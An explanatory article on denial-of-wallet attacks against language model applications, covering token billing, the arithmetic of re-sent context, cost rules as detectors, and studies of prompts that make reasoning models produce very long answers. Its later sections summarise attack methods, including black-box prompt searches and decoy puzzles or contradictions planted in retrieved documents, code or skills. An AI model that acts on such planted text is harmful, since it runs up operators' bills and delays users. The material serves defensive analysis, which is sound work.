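# Attacks that run up the cost of language model applications, and cost monitoring as a way to detect them

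## How language model applications are billed and what an attacker can exhaust

A language model application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply, such as a support chatbot, search assistant or coding tool. Many of these applications rent the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and pay by use. An attacker can therefore run up the victim's bill by making the application do extra work, without stealing data or getting the model to produce anything forbidden. Security researchers call this denial of wallet, an attack whose harm is the victim's spending on metered services, whether or not the service goes down. The input, document or tool result that sets off the extra work is a high-cost trigger. One defence is a cost rule, which monitors metered use and raises an alarm or stops a run when that use crosses a threshold.

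### What the provider meters

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot. The question goes first to the host, the software that runs the chatbot, keeps the conversation history and sends each call to the model provider. The host puts the shop's standing instructions, and often some product information, in front of the question. The provider splits all of this text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and charges for each of these input tokens. The model then writes its reply token by token, and the provider charges a higher rate for these output tokens.

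As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same two rates for GPT-6.2 Sol and rates four times as high for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the question and its instructions come to 1,500 tokens and the reply to 400, the shop pays Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates of 0.3 cents for the input and 0.4 cents for the output, or 0.7 cents in all. A thousand such questions cost $7, and nobody at the shop is likely to look at any single one.

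Many current models also think before they answer, producing reasoning tokens that the customer often cannot see. Providers bill these tokens at the output rate (Adi, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*). If the model produces 2,000 of them for the customer's question, the request costs $0.027 instead of $0.007, though the visible reply is no longer than before.

An application incurs more kinds of cost when it is an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Some tools have their own fees. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI also charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches, and between $0.03 and $1.92 for each 20-minute session of a container, an isolated machine on which the model can run code. Tool descriptions also use tokens, because the host sends them with the request. Anthropic says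 the definitions for its browser-control tools take about 6,600 tokens.

The largest cost of a tool call is usually its result, which the host feeds to the model as input. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. At Sonnet 5.5's price, the page costs half a cent and the paper 25 cents, about 36 times the cost of the whole chat request above. Anthropic charges no separate fee for fetching either one, so an operator who watched only tool fees would miss the difference.

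Each new call must also carry the earlier messages and tool results so that the model can follow the conversation, and the provider bills them as input again. The 25-cent paper can cost another 25 cents on every later call, so over many turns the total charge grows faster than the conversation. The title of *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) refers to tool content that survives across turns and keeps incurring charges. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores text that the model has already processed. On Sonnet 5.5, reading a cached token costs a twentieth of the normal input price, so the 25-cent paper would add 1.25 cents per call after a first write at 1.25 times the normal price. The cache with this write price lasts five minutes.

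### Budget limits and the two outcomes

A budget limit is a ceiling on tokens, calls, time or money for a request, session, user or account. The smallest limit is the maximum output for a single request, and the model stops writing when it reaches it. Developers have little reason to set this maximum low to increase throughput, because only the tokens that the model writes, not the maximum, count against Anthropic's rate limit, according to its *Rate limits* documentation. Anthropic also lets developers cap how many tokens a fetched page can add.

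A session budget covers one conversation or one run of an agent. The host keeps a running total of the cost and ends the session when the total reaches a set figure. The operator generally has to enforce this budget, because providers set their own limits at a higher level. OpenAI applies its rate limits to organisations and projects, not to individual users, according to its *Rate limits* guide. An abusive user of the shop's chatbot therefore draws on the same allowance as all the others, unless the shop adds its own quotas.

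Rate limits restrict how fast a customer can use a model. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and separately caps monthly spending for each of its standard customer tiers. Comparing the two shows how little the rate limits protect a budget. The table uses Sonnet 5.5's list price and assumes traffic at the full input and output limits, with no caching.

| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Spend per minute at full rate | Time to reach the cap |
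|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2 million | 400,000 | $8 | about 1 hour |
| Build | $1,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $20 | 50 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $40 | about 3.5 days |

A real attack would probably take longer, because Anthropic limits how fast an organisation's usage may climb and the attacker has to get that much traffic through the application. However, tokens read from the cache are billed but don't count towards the input limit.

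The effect of reaching a monthly cap matters more than the cap's size. Once an organisation reaches its cap, Anthropic pauses its use of the service until the first day of the next month, unless the customer requests a higher limit sooner. Customers with individually negotiated limits have no monthly cap. OpenAI's *Spend limits* guide describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard spend limit makes further requests fail. The hard limit does not take effect instantly, so recorded spending can slightly exceed it.

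If the application has no spending limit, an attack can therefore keep increasing the bill until somebody notices. A limit caps the bill, but once the attack has used up the budget, the application refuses its real users. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) made the same observation in *Denial of Wallet* about serverless computing, a kind of cloud service that runs small programs on demand and bills for their running time. They wrote that timeouts and throttling shift the attack from exhausting finances to exhausting resources. If an attacker uses up the shop's $500 on the third of the month, either the chatbot stays offline for about four weeks or the shop asks for a higher cap, which the attacker can also use up.

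The effect of an attack depends on which limit it reaches first. A maximum output length cuts off one long answer, a session budget ends one task, and an organisation-wide cap stops everything that runs on the account, including products the attacker never touched. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers set lower limits for part of an organisation (a "workspace" at Anthropic, a "project" at OpenAI), which keeps an attack on one product from using up the others' budget.

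### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker is a user who types prompts into the application and tries to make it write at length, read very long inputs or start expensive tool calls. Hatagale's *What is a denial of wallet attack?* adds agent tasks that loop or branch into many smaller calls. The operator pays because the calls are made under the operator's account. Quotas per user help as long as accounts are hard to get, but Kelly and colleagues pointed to attackers who register fake users in bulk. An application that works without a login has little besides network addresses on which to base quotas.

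An attacker can also plant a high-cost trigger in content that the application will retrieve later, such as a web page or a shared document. The attacker may never contact the application. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists attacks of this sort that reach reasoning models through retrieval or search. The operator pays here too, but the usage record attributes the usage to an innocent user who asked an ordinary question, and a per-user quota would lock that user out.

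An attacker who controls a tool can do more than one who plants a fixed document. Agents often call remote tools that other parties run, for instance over the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A malicious or compromised tool can send a new response each time the agent calls it, and can adapt that response to what the agent did last. In the threat model of Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the attacker needs only to control what the tool returns. The attacker has no access to the victim's credentials or files and cannot alter the model, and the task may be as ordinary as a weather lookup. The owner of the account behind the agent pays the bill, and for a coding agent that may be a single programmer.

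An API key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to charge. An attacker who steals one can call the provider directly, bypassing the application's session budgets and user quotas as well as the operator's content filters. Only the provider's limits still apply. The account holder pays for these calls unless the provider agrees to waive the charge.

The customer carries the risk by commercial arrangement, and other industries have settled this differently. In a January 2009 discussion of cloud billing that began with Cohen (2009), *Cloud Attack*, one participant compared the problem with click fraud, in which someone clicks on a competitor's online advertisements to use up the advertising budget. He wrote that Google and Yahoo had accepted responsibility for dealing with click fraud and treated it as a cost of doing business, whereas Amazon left its cloud customers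 to protect themselves. Token billing looks more like Amazon's arrangement, because it leaves customers to configure caps and alerts.

### Origins and names

The 2009 discussion was about what Christofer Hoff, then chief security architect at Unisys, had called economic denial of sustainability. Cloud customers pay for what they use, so an attacker who disguises requests as legitimate use can "drive costs to unmanageable levels". Several participants replied that this was an old problem, and one recalled pranksters of the early PC era who advertised a company's toll-free sales number as a free sex line. Hoff agreed that it wasn't particularly new, but he complained that most businesses moving to the cloud lacked Amazon's or Yahoo's resources for detecting such abuse and expected their provider to do it for them. The Daily Swig's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources*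 traces Hoff's term to 2008 and "denial of wallet" to a Twitter user in 2013.

Kelly and colleagues published what they described as the first academic analysis of denial of wallet, which they defined as deliberately and continually triggering serverless functions on a mass scale so that inflated usage bills exhaust the victim's finances. A serverless platform responds to a flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server by adding capacity and charging for it. An attacker who wants to run up the bill can also work slowly. Kelly and colleagues proposed the "leech", a program that sends requests indefinitely at a rate too low for a firewall to flag. They also warned that if a defence adapts to recent traffic, a patient attacker can gradually skew its baseline for normal traffic. Much of this work was theory and simulation, since they knew of no publicly recorded attack at the time.

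Two inputs of the same length can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes inputs built to push that energy or delay towards its maximum. Language models were especially exposed, partly because of how they split text into tokens. One misspelling in a 16-letter word raised its count from four tokens to seven. One method of searching for such inputs used the model's internal parameters, while another only sent queries and kept the inputs that took longest. On language models, energy use and delay often rose by a factor of 30. A 50-character input to Microsoft's Azure translation service lengthened the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, though outsiders could not measure the energy that Microsoft's servers used.

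Shumailov and colleagues also noted that providers of machine learning services could charge per query, regardless of how much energy the query used. Under that pricing, the provider bears the extra cost of a sponge example. Billing by the token passes much of that cost on to the customer, so a sponge example can also work as a denial-of-wallet attack.

Researchers have not settled on one name for the overlap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use "resource consumption attacks", mainly for attacks that make a model generate too much, and complain that inconsistent terminology has fragmented the field. Another survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), uses its title as the name for research on sponge attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, uses the broader heading "unbounded consumption" for language model applications, and Hatagale treats denial of wallet as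 the economic form of unbounded consumption. "Denial of wallet" also varies in scope. Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, reserve it for attacks that raise costs without affecting the service, which would exclude an attack that reaches a spend cap and takes the application down.

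## The arithmetic of runaway cost and why it shows in the usage record

A short formula describes how fast re-sending the history drives up an agent's bill. An operator can use it to estimate what a long run will cost and how early a cost rule would stop it.

### Adding up the re-sent history

Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens. The first call sends P tokens, the second sends P + T, the third sends P + 2T, and the Nth sends P + (N − 1)T. Adding up all N calls gives the total that Zhang and colleagues derive in *Persistent Billable State*:

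total input = N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T

Suppose a run starts with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and each tool result adds 800, about a third of Anthropic's estimate for an average web page. Over 20 calls, the input totals 172,000 tokens, with 20,000 from the prompt and 152,000 from the results. Over 40 calls it totals 664,000, so twice as many calls need nearly four times the input. The 19 results in the shorter run contain only 15,200 tokens, but the provider bills each result ten times on average, and 20 times in the longer run.

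*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) expresses the same growth as a "turn elasticity", the percentage by which input rises when the number of turns rises by 1%. The elasticity is 1 when there is no history to re-send. It approaches 2 in a long run, and in the example it reaches 1.93 at 20 calls. It can exceed 2 in a short run if each turn adds more than twice the length of the first prompt, for example when a tool returns very long results.

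The formula assumes that the host re-sends everything. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares this with a host that limits each call to a fixed number of tokens, for instance by summarising or dropping old text. Total input then grows only in proportion to the number of calls. If the host in the example allowed 5,000 tokens per call, 40 calls could use at most 200,000 tokens, less than a third of the 664,000. However, the host might discard something the task needs.

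Cumulative input in ordinary chat may also grow less steeply than the formula predicts. *Green SARC* (2026) replays 8,902 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with a chatbot, and finds that this growth slows as conversations get longer. It concludes that quadratic growth is a fault of naive agent software, not an inherent property of conversation. I expect these conversations to be a poor guide to agents, since chats contain few of the long tool results that drive the growth.

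### What caching changes

At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million input tokens, the input costs 34 cents for the 20-call run and $1.33 for the 40-call run. Prompt caching can remove most of this cost. In the best case, the provider finds all the earlier text in the cache on every call and bills it at a twentieth of the normal price. The host then pays the write price (1.25 times the normal price) only for the first prompt and each new tool result.

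| Calls | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 172,000 | $0.34 | $0.06 |
| 40 | 664,000 | $1.33 | $0.14 |
| 80 | 2,608,000 | $5.22 | $0.41 |

With perfect caching, going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the cost by 2.6 instead of 3.9. Caching cuts the quadratic part of the cost to a twentieth but doesn't remove it. After about 50 calls, that part exceeds the rest of the cost, and the host has spent more on re-reading old text than on storing new text. *The Harness Effect* (2026) gives a higher usual price for a cached token, roughly a tenth of the base rate. At that price, the 40-call run would cost 21 cents.

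Actual savings can fall well short of the table. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) estimates that perfect caching would cover 1,021,000 of the 1,022,000 input tokens that a single agent used in one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured caching in 20 sessions on each of two services. On Mistral, 57.9% of input tokens were cached, which cut the cost by 50.2%. On Groq, 2.0% were cached, which cut the cost by 0.9%. Long pauses also reduce savings, because the first call after the cache expires is charged for the whole history again.

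Caching also makes output a larger share of the bill. *The Harness Effect* cites reports of about 100 input tokens for every output token in production agents. At that ratio, the 40-call run would produce about 6,600 output tokens, which would cost 6.6 cents. That is 5% of the input cost without caching, but nearly half of the input cost with it.

### Two measures of an attack's size

Zhang and colleagues use two measures for the size of an attack. One is the Cost Amplification Factor (CAF), which is the total input over a session divided by the input of its first call. The first call's input includes what the user typed and everything the host sends with it, such as standing instructions. In the example, the CAF is 172 after 20 calls and 664 after 40.

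Because the CAF is based on token counts, it can be compared across providers with different prices. However, it depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. If the prompt in the 40-call run had 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the total input would rise to 824,000 tokens and the operator would pay more, but the CAF would fall to 165, about a quarter of its original value. A high CAF is also normal for agents. Zhang and colleagues tested six model families, and the median CAF for legitimate sessions was between 24 and 55 in five of them. In the sixth it was 1.0, the value for a session with only one call.

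The other measure is cumulative priced exposure. After each call, the host multiplies the input and output token counts by their listed prices and adds the results to a running total. This covers attacks that the CAF misses. If a single prompt makes a model produce 30,000 reasoning tokens, the CAF is still 1 because there was only one call, but the priced exposure at Sonnet 5.5's rates is 30 cents.

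Priced exposure can differ from the bill because it uses list prices, without the discount for cached input. With perfect caching, the 40-call run would have $1.33 of priced exposure from its input but cost the operator 14 cents. Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate "effective" cost to account for caching. An operator who sets a dollar limit needs to know which of the two the software adds up, because a limit on priced exposure would stop this run long before it had cost that much.

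### Do shorter prompts do more damage?

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a short puzzle makes a reasoning model produce very long reasoning. It defines amplification as the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, divided by the number of tokens in the prompt. This measure differs from the CAF, which compares input with input.

They then claim to prove that the best attack uses the shortest prompt that still brings the model close to its maximum output. The proof covers two ways in which a provider might limit output:

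- Under a fixed cap, the model can generate up to a set number of tokens. The amplification is the cap divided by the prompt length, so with a cap of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt gets a ratio of 320 and a 1,000-token prompt gets 32.
- Under window filling, the model can generate until the prompt and output together fill its context window, the most text it can process at once. The amplification is the window size divided by the prompt length, minus one.

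In both cases, a shorter prompt gives a higher ratio, provided that the attack reaches the maximum output regardless of prompt length. The proof relies heavily on this explicit assumption, which may fail if a very short prompt leaves too little room for a puzzle that keeps the model generating text.

The theorem also includes the claim that short prompts maximise the provider's cost, but I don't think this follows under a fixed cap. The proof relies on a lemma that a higher ratio means a higher cost, but the lemma holds the prompt length constant, and the theorem varies it. In the paper's model, the provider's cost is aL + b(LG + G²), where L is the prompt length, G is the number of generated tokens, and a and b are positive constants. If G stays at the cap, a longer prompt raises the cost. It also raises the bill when tokens are priced individually. With 32,000 output tokens, a call to Sonnet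 5.5 would cost 32.02 cents for the 100-token prompt and 32.2 cents for the 1,000-token one, even though the longer prompt's ratio is ten times lower.

The claim about cost does hold under window filling, because a shorter prompt leaves room for more output. For the provider's computing cost, the claim also requires b times the window size to be greater than a, which the authors reasonably expect of modern models.

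Total tokens or dollars are a better measure of the harm to an operator than the ratio of output to prompt tokens. In the experiments, the attack prompts that averaged 59 tokens had the highest ratio, but those that averaged 180 tokens drew slightly more output (18,759 tokens against 17,096), although the difference is within the reported spread. It's also unclear why the attacker would care about the ratio, because Liu and colleagues assume a flat-fee subscription that limits the number of messages, so a longer prompt costs the attacker nothing extra.

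### Why the attacker cannot hide the cost

The case for cost rules rests on the fact that in a denial-of-wallet attack, the operator can measure the harm itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker wants to increase the victim's metered use.
2. The attacker can change the wording, the format, the timing or the order of the tools without giving up that aim.
3. A rule that adds up metered use therefore tracks the quantity that the attacker is trying to raise, however the attack is worded.
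4. If an attack stays below the rule's threshold in a session, it has also spent less than the threshold in that session.

Zhang and colleagues make much the same argument about the attacks they built. Some vary the text of the tool results, some spread the work over several tools, and others start small or make the model write more instead of read more. But all of them still have to use more input, more calls or more money. A content filter that accepts a tool result as harmless does not limit how often the provider will bill for that result afterwards.

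In the earlier example, without caching, the input alone costs a total of 9.2 cents after ten calls and 11 cents after eleven. A limit of 10 cents of priced exposure, the middle of the three settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, would therefore stop the run after the eleventh call. The leakage (what the attack has spent by then) would be 11 cents instead of the $1.33 that 40 calls would have cost. An attacker who knew the limit could stop after ten calls and run up 9.2 cents without triggering it.

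In this example the leakage exceeds the limit by 1 cent, because the rule acts between calls and cannot recover the cost of the call that crossed the threshold. A single call that generated 32,000 tokens would cost 32 cents before the rule could act, so this kind of session limit also needs a maximum output length for each call.

Liu and colleagues analyse stealth by treating detection as a choice between two probability distributions, one for ordinary pairs of prompt and response and the other for the attacker's pairs. They show that as the two distributions converge, even the best possible detector does little better than guessing at random. But the length of the response is part of the pair, so an attack cannot match the ordinary distribution and also produce much longer responses.

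A standard inequality gives the size of the trade-off. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The average attack response can be longer than the average ordinary one by at most d times the maximum response length. Suppose that maximum is 32,000 tokens and d is 0.05. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, the best detector would be wrong 47.5% of the time, but the attacker would gain at most 1,600 tokens per request on average, or 1.6 cents at Sonnet 5.5's output price. To gain more, the attacker needs a larger d, and a detector that looked only at length could use that difference.

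### What the argument leaves out

High cost is necessary for this kind of attack, but it doesn't prove that one is happening. Liu and colleagues included 30 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in their comparisons. The questions averaged 123 tokens and the responses 11,926, a ratio of 97 output tokens to each input token. The attack prompts that averaged 180 tokens had a ratio of 104. A rule based on this ratio could hardly distinguish those attacks from legitimate but difficult questions.

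Long agent tasks have the same problem. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that explore street photographs to work out where they are or to find nearby objects. An agent may take up to 40 steps, and each step adds an image and text that the model rereads at every later step. The input therefore grows much as it does in the worked example, with no attacker involved. Mao and colleagues avoided some of this cost by compressing the history, which cut the tokens used by the model that plans the next move by 57–61% with little loss of accuracy. An operator who did the same could probably set a lower threshold without interrupting more real work.

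Sometimes cost doesn't distinguish attack sessions from legitimate ones. In the caching measurements by Zhang and colleagues, attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as legitimate ones. This is consistent with the argument, since attacks that cost about as much as normal work do little financial damage per session. But a rule strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of normal work. Because attacks are rare, even a small share of costly legitimate sessions could produce most of the alarms.

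The bound in step 4 also applies only to the total that the rule tracks. If the rule starts from zero with each session, an attacker can spread the work over many sessions and cause total damage of up to the threshold multiplied by the number of sessions. A rule that also totals spending by account or by day limits this, at least until the attacker obtains more accounts.

Cost rules offer little protection against attacks that are cheap to run. If someone gets the shop's chatbot from the previous section to reveal another customer's address, the request might cost the same 0.7 cents as an ordinary question, because retrieving one record takes no unusual amount of work. Copying the whole customer database through the chatbot might trigger a cost rule, but only because of the volume. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe cost controls as complementary to defences that examine content.

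The choice of unit also matters. A rule that counts calls would give the same result for the 40-call run whether each tool result had 800 tokens or 8,000, although the uncached input cost would rise from $1.33 to $12.56. A rule that counts only output would miss nearly all of either run. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, sensibly reports output tokens because caching makes input much cheaper, but an operator can't rely on that when an attacker controls how much input there is.

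A host that estimates usage from the visible answer would also miss hidden reasoning tokens, so it has to use the provider's token counts. A dollar limit covers input, output and reasoning together, as long as the host uses the right price for each kind of token and includes tool fees.

The provider can have the same problem with its own customers. In the flat-fee subscriptions that Liu and colleagues consider, the provider limits the number of messages but pays for the computing time. A subscriber can stay well within the message quota and still cost the provider far more than an ordinary user by sending a few messages that each cause very long reasoning.

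## Experiments with single prompts that cause very long answers

A language model runs once for each token of its answer and stops when it produces a special end token or reaches its maximum output length. A one-sentence prompt can therefore be expensive to answer if it keeps the model from producing the end token.

If a model had the same chance of stopping after every token, its average answer length in tokens would be one divided by that chance. The shop chatbot's 400-token reply would correspond to a chance of 0.25%. If an attacker lowered the chance to 0.01%, the average answer would be 10,000 tokens, which costs 10 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's output price instead of 0.4 cents. Real models don't stop at random, but small changes in the chance of stopping can still have large effects on the bill.

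Reasoning models are easier to exploit because how long they reason depends on how they interpret the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in their survey that even a sum such as 2+3 can trigger long, repetitive reasoning.

### Two ways to lengthen an answer

Several earlier attacks lengthened answers by delaying the end token directly. They searched for a string that makes the end token unlikely at every step, or that pushes the model into repeating a phrase. The attacker usually needs the model's internal parameters to find such a string, which often looks like gibberish.

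The other way is to give the model something it can't easily resolve, such as a difficult puzzle, a problem with a missing premise or a source that contradicts itself. The model can still stop normally, but it keeps generating more checks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction based on the model's output. They call it "overthinking" when the output stays on the task but runs too long, and "unbounded drift" when the model loses the task or falls into a loop. Overthinking can turn into drift during a single answer. An operator who reads the logs would probably notice a loop, but could mistake overthinking for normal work on a hard question.

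### How attackers search for the prompts

The attacks differ most in how much the attacker must know about the model. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text and read the reply but cannot see the model's internals. Their program sends a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the answer and uses the count to choose the next prompt. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the program searches a much smaller space of numbers and converts each point into words using the vocabulary of a freely available model. The slides for their conference talk (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of finding an effective prompt at 10 to 50 cents.

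*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also needs only black-box access but starts from ordinary maths problems. The attack splits each problem into its premises and its question. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, then swaps questions between problems and adds or removes premises until the parts no longer fit together. Candidates score higher if they produce longer answers with more words of hesitation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, answers averaged 18,315 tokens with the best setting of this combined score, against 6,258 with a score based only on length.

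Both searches become more expensive for the attacker as they succeed, because each better prompt produces another long answer. A budget of 100,000 output tokens covers only 24 answers at the 4,096-token maximum that Li and colleagues used. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second language model to write puzzles and rewarding it for the predicted rather than actual length of the victim's reasoning. A small network makes the prediction from the internal state of an open model in about 0.2 milliseconds. Its predictions correlated with the actual lengths at 0.75 on the model used for training and 0.56 on a different one. The attacker needs access to an open model's internal state during training, but can then send the finished puzzles to any model.

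In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a 20-token prefix in front of an ordinary question. In the main version, the attacker has the model's parameters and adjusts the prefix until the answer opens with self-doubt and keeps returning to it. They prove a lower bound on the expected length of the answer, but the proof depends on the assumption that the end token becomes less likely as the attack's scores for attention and uncertainty improve. An experiment gives this assumption some support, since aiming only for the opening doubt produced 8,088 tokens on average, and adding the other two scores raised this to 13,346.

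Miao and colleagues describe a second version as black-box, but it appears to score prefixes by the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens. Li and colleagues note that popular APIs typically don't return these probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text might be unable to use this version as described.

### How long the answers became

| Study | Attacker's access | Models | Comparison | Result |
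|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Sends prompts and reads answers | Eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | Four earlier black-box methods | Longest answers on seven models at all search budgets; an older method won on Llama 3.2 at very low budgets |
| Liu and colleagues | Reads an open model's internals in training, then only sends prompts | Seven open models, plus Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | Ordinary queries and earlier attacks | 18,759 tokens on average, 6–7 times as many as ordinary queries |
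| Wang and colleagues | Sends prompts and reads answers | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unedited problems and problems with a missing premise | Longest answer up to 26.1 times as long as with unedited problems |
| Miao and colleagues | Model parameters, or token probabilities in the second version | Three open models | The same questions without the prefix, and more than ten other methods | Average answer up to 31.5 times as long, or 18.5 times in the second version |

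If the shop's model behaved like those Liu and colleagues tested, one of their prompts would cost the shop about 19 cents at Sonnet 5.5's price. Around 2,600 such requests would use up its $500 monthly cap, compared with 18,500 ordinary questions at 2.7 cents each. Even the 60-token prompts from the previous section, which led to answers averaging 17,096 tokens, would cost 17 cents each.

The amplification depends on the baseline. The average response of 18,759 tokens is 104 times as long as the prompts that produced it and 6–7 times as long as responses to ordinary queries. But it's only 1.35 times what the best earlier attack achieved, and 1.6 times the average response to the AIME competition questions in the same study. An operator whose customers mostly ask simple questions would therefore see a much bigger increase in response length than one who runs a maths tutor.

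The 26.1-fold increase in the study by Wang and colleagues is also a best case. It is the length of DeepSeek-R1's longest answer to an edited MATH problem (12,206 tokens) divided by that of its longest answer to an unedited one (467 tokens). On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the average answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash grew only from 455 tokens to 594.

A larger relative increase in answer length doesn't always mean a higher cost. On MATH, the attack made DeepSeek-R1's average answer 25 times as long and Qwen3-Thinking's only 3.6 times as long. Yet Qwen3-Thinking averaged 13,007 tokens under attack, compared with 8,817 for DeepSeek-R1, because its answers were already ten times as long as DeepSeek-R1's without the attack.

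Even within this study, the baseline for the same model and dataset changes. DeepSeek-R1's answers to unedited SVAMP problems averaged 202 tokens in the main experiment and 685 in a later test, perhaps because the questions differed. In the later test, Wang and colleagues used a small open model to find prompts and then sent them to the larger models, whose average answers became 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. DeepSeek-R1's average answer became 3.6 times as long, but the multiple would have been 12 with the baseline from the main experiment.

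The results of Miao and colleagues vary just as widely. On grade-school maths questions, a model with 7 billion parameters gave answers that were on average 31.5 times as long under attack, up from 424 tokens to 13,346. On another set of maths questions, the answers of a larger model, QwQ-32b, became 1.7 times as long, up from an average of 3,956 tokens to 6,915.

### What the maximum output hides

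All of these experiments set a maximum output length, which limits both the cost and how many times longer an attack can make an answer. Miao and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens. QwQ-32b used an average of 3,956 tokens on those maths questions without an attack, so no attack could have made its average answer more than 4.1 times as long. Larger multiples are easier to reach when a model normally answers briefly and the limit is high.

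The maximum can also hide how bad an attack might be. In their comparison of the eight models, Li and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, so an answer that would have ended at 5,000 tokens and one that would never have ended would both be recorded as 4,096. The comparison therefore couldn't detect the "infinite thinking" in their paper's title.

The same limit also helps protect operators. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, a limit of 4,096 tokens caps the output cost of an answer at 4.1 cents, and a limit of 16,384 tokens caps it at 16.4 cents, whatever the prompt. In a simulated service under attack, Miao and colleagues found that a limit of 8,192 tokens cut the average number of requests running at once from 17.4 to 6.2, compared with 2.2 without an attack. Limiting each user's request rate had almost no effect, with an average of 16.4 requests still running at once. But a low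 token limit can cut off long answers that real users need, a side effect that Li and colleagues found with several defences.

The maximum applies to each request, so an attacker can send the same prompt again. None of the direct-prompt attacks in the table was tested through an application like the shop's chatbot, which has standing instructions to discuss only the shop's products. Such instructions might make the model refuse a puzzle right away, or give it one more thing to reason about.

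### Slowing down a shared server

When an operator runs a model on its own machines, long answers use up its computing time. Li and colleagues tested this on a private server with 16 Ascend processors. They report that five attack requests per minute were enough to degrade the service significantly. In the worst cases, response times rose up to 100-fold, throughput fell to 1% of normal, and the service failed completely. According to their slides, GPU memory use doubled in one test, and some processes eventually crashed.

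The 1% figure in *ThinkTrap* was measured on the private server, but the abstract gives it in the same sentence as the request limits of commercial platforms, so readers could think the attack had slowed down a commercial service. It's unclear how well the result applies to a large provider. If the 4,096-token maximum applied in this test too, five requests per minute would have required at most about 340 output tokens per second, so the server may have had little spare capacity.

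Miao and colleagues ran a much smaller server test, with a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, and found milder effects. They sent 20 requests per minute, a tenth of them attacks. Unfinished requests piled up, users waited two to three times as long for the first token, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens per second to fewer than 60.

Liu and colleagues simulated the effect instead. With 10% attack traffic and a maximum of 32,000 tokens per response, the attacks took up 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. An attack request therefore used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, whereas in their main results attacks produced only 6–7 times as many tokens. The difference may arise because later tokens in a long answer take more computation, or because the simulation used different ordinary requests.

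### When the attacker plants the text

In the experiments so far, the attacker sends the prompt. If the attacker instead plants the trigger in text that the application retrieves, an innocent user waits longer for the answer and may pay for the extra tokens. The attacker then has a reason to keep the answer correct, because a wrong answer might lead the user to inspect the source.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025) introduced this kind of attack on reasoning models. The attacker hides a decoy problem, such as a planning puzzle or a translation task, in the retrieved text. The model works on the decoy in its reasoning, then answers the user's actual question. Since providers often hide the reasoning, the user may notice only the delay. *OverThink* reports tests on proprietary and open models in which reasoning tokens increased by factors of 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions,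 while the answers remained correct in context. Decoys in images had a much smaller effect, increasing reasoning by up to 2.7 times. On coding agents, decoys placed in code, README files or skills (instruction files that an agent loads for a task) increased reasoning by up to 17 times.

Miao and colleagues reran four versions of OverThink for comparison and got far weaker results. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attacks made answers to grade-school maths questions only 1.2 to 2 times as long. On QwQ-32b, all four versions made answers to one set of maths questions slightly or considerably shorter. This isn't a fair replication, because they used different models and asked maths questions instead of questions about a retrieved text. They also had an interest in beating the older attack. But the results suggest that the large multiples reported for OverThink don't carry over to every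 model and task.

*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) plants a contradiction instead of a decoy. It targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Each planted passage states a rule about how many of its claims are true, then supplies evidence that breaks the rule. The model repeatedly tries to reconcile the two, which makes its output longer. Another program rewrites the passage's style to lengthen the output further, but the contradiction causes most of the increase.

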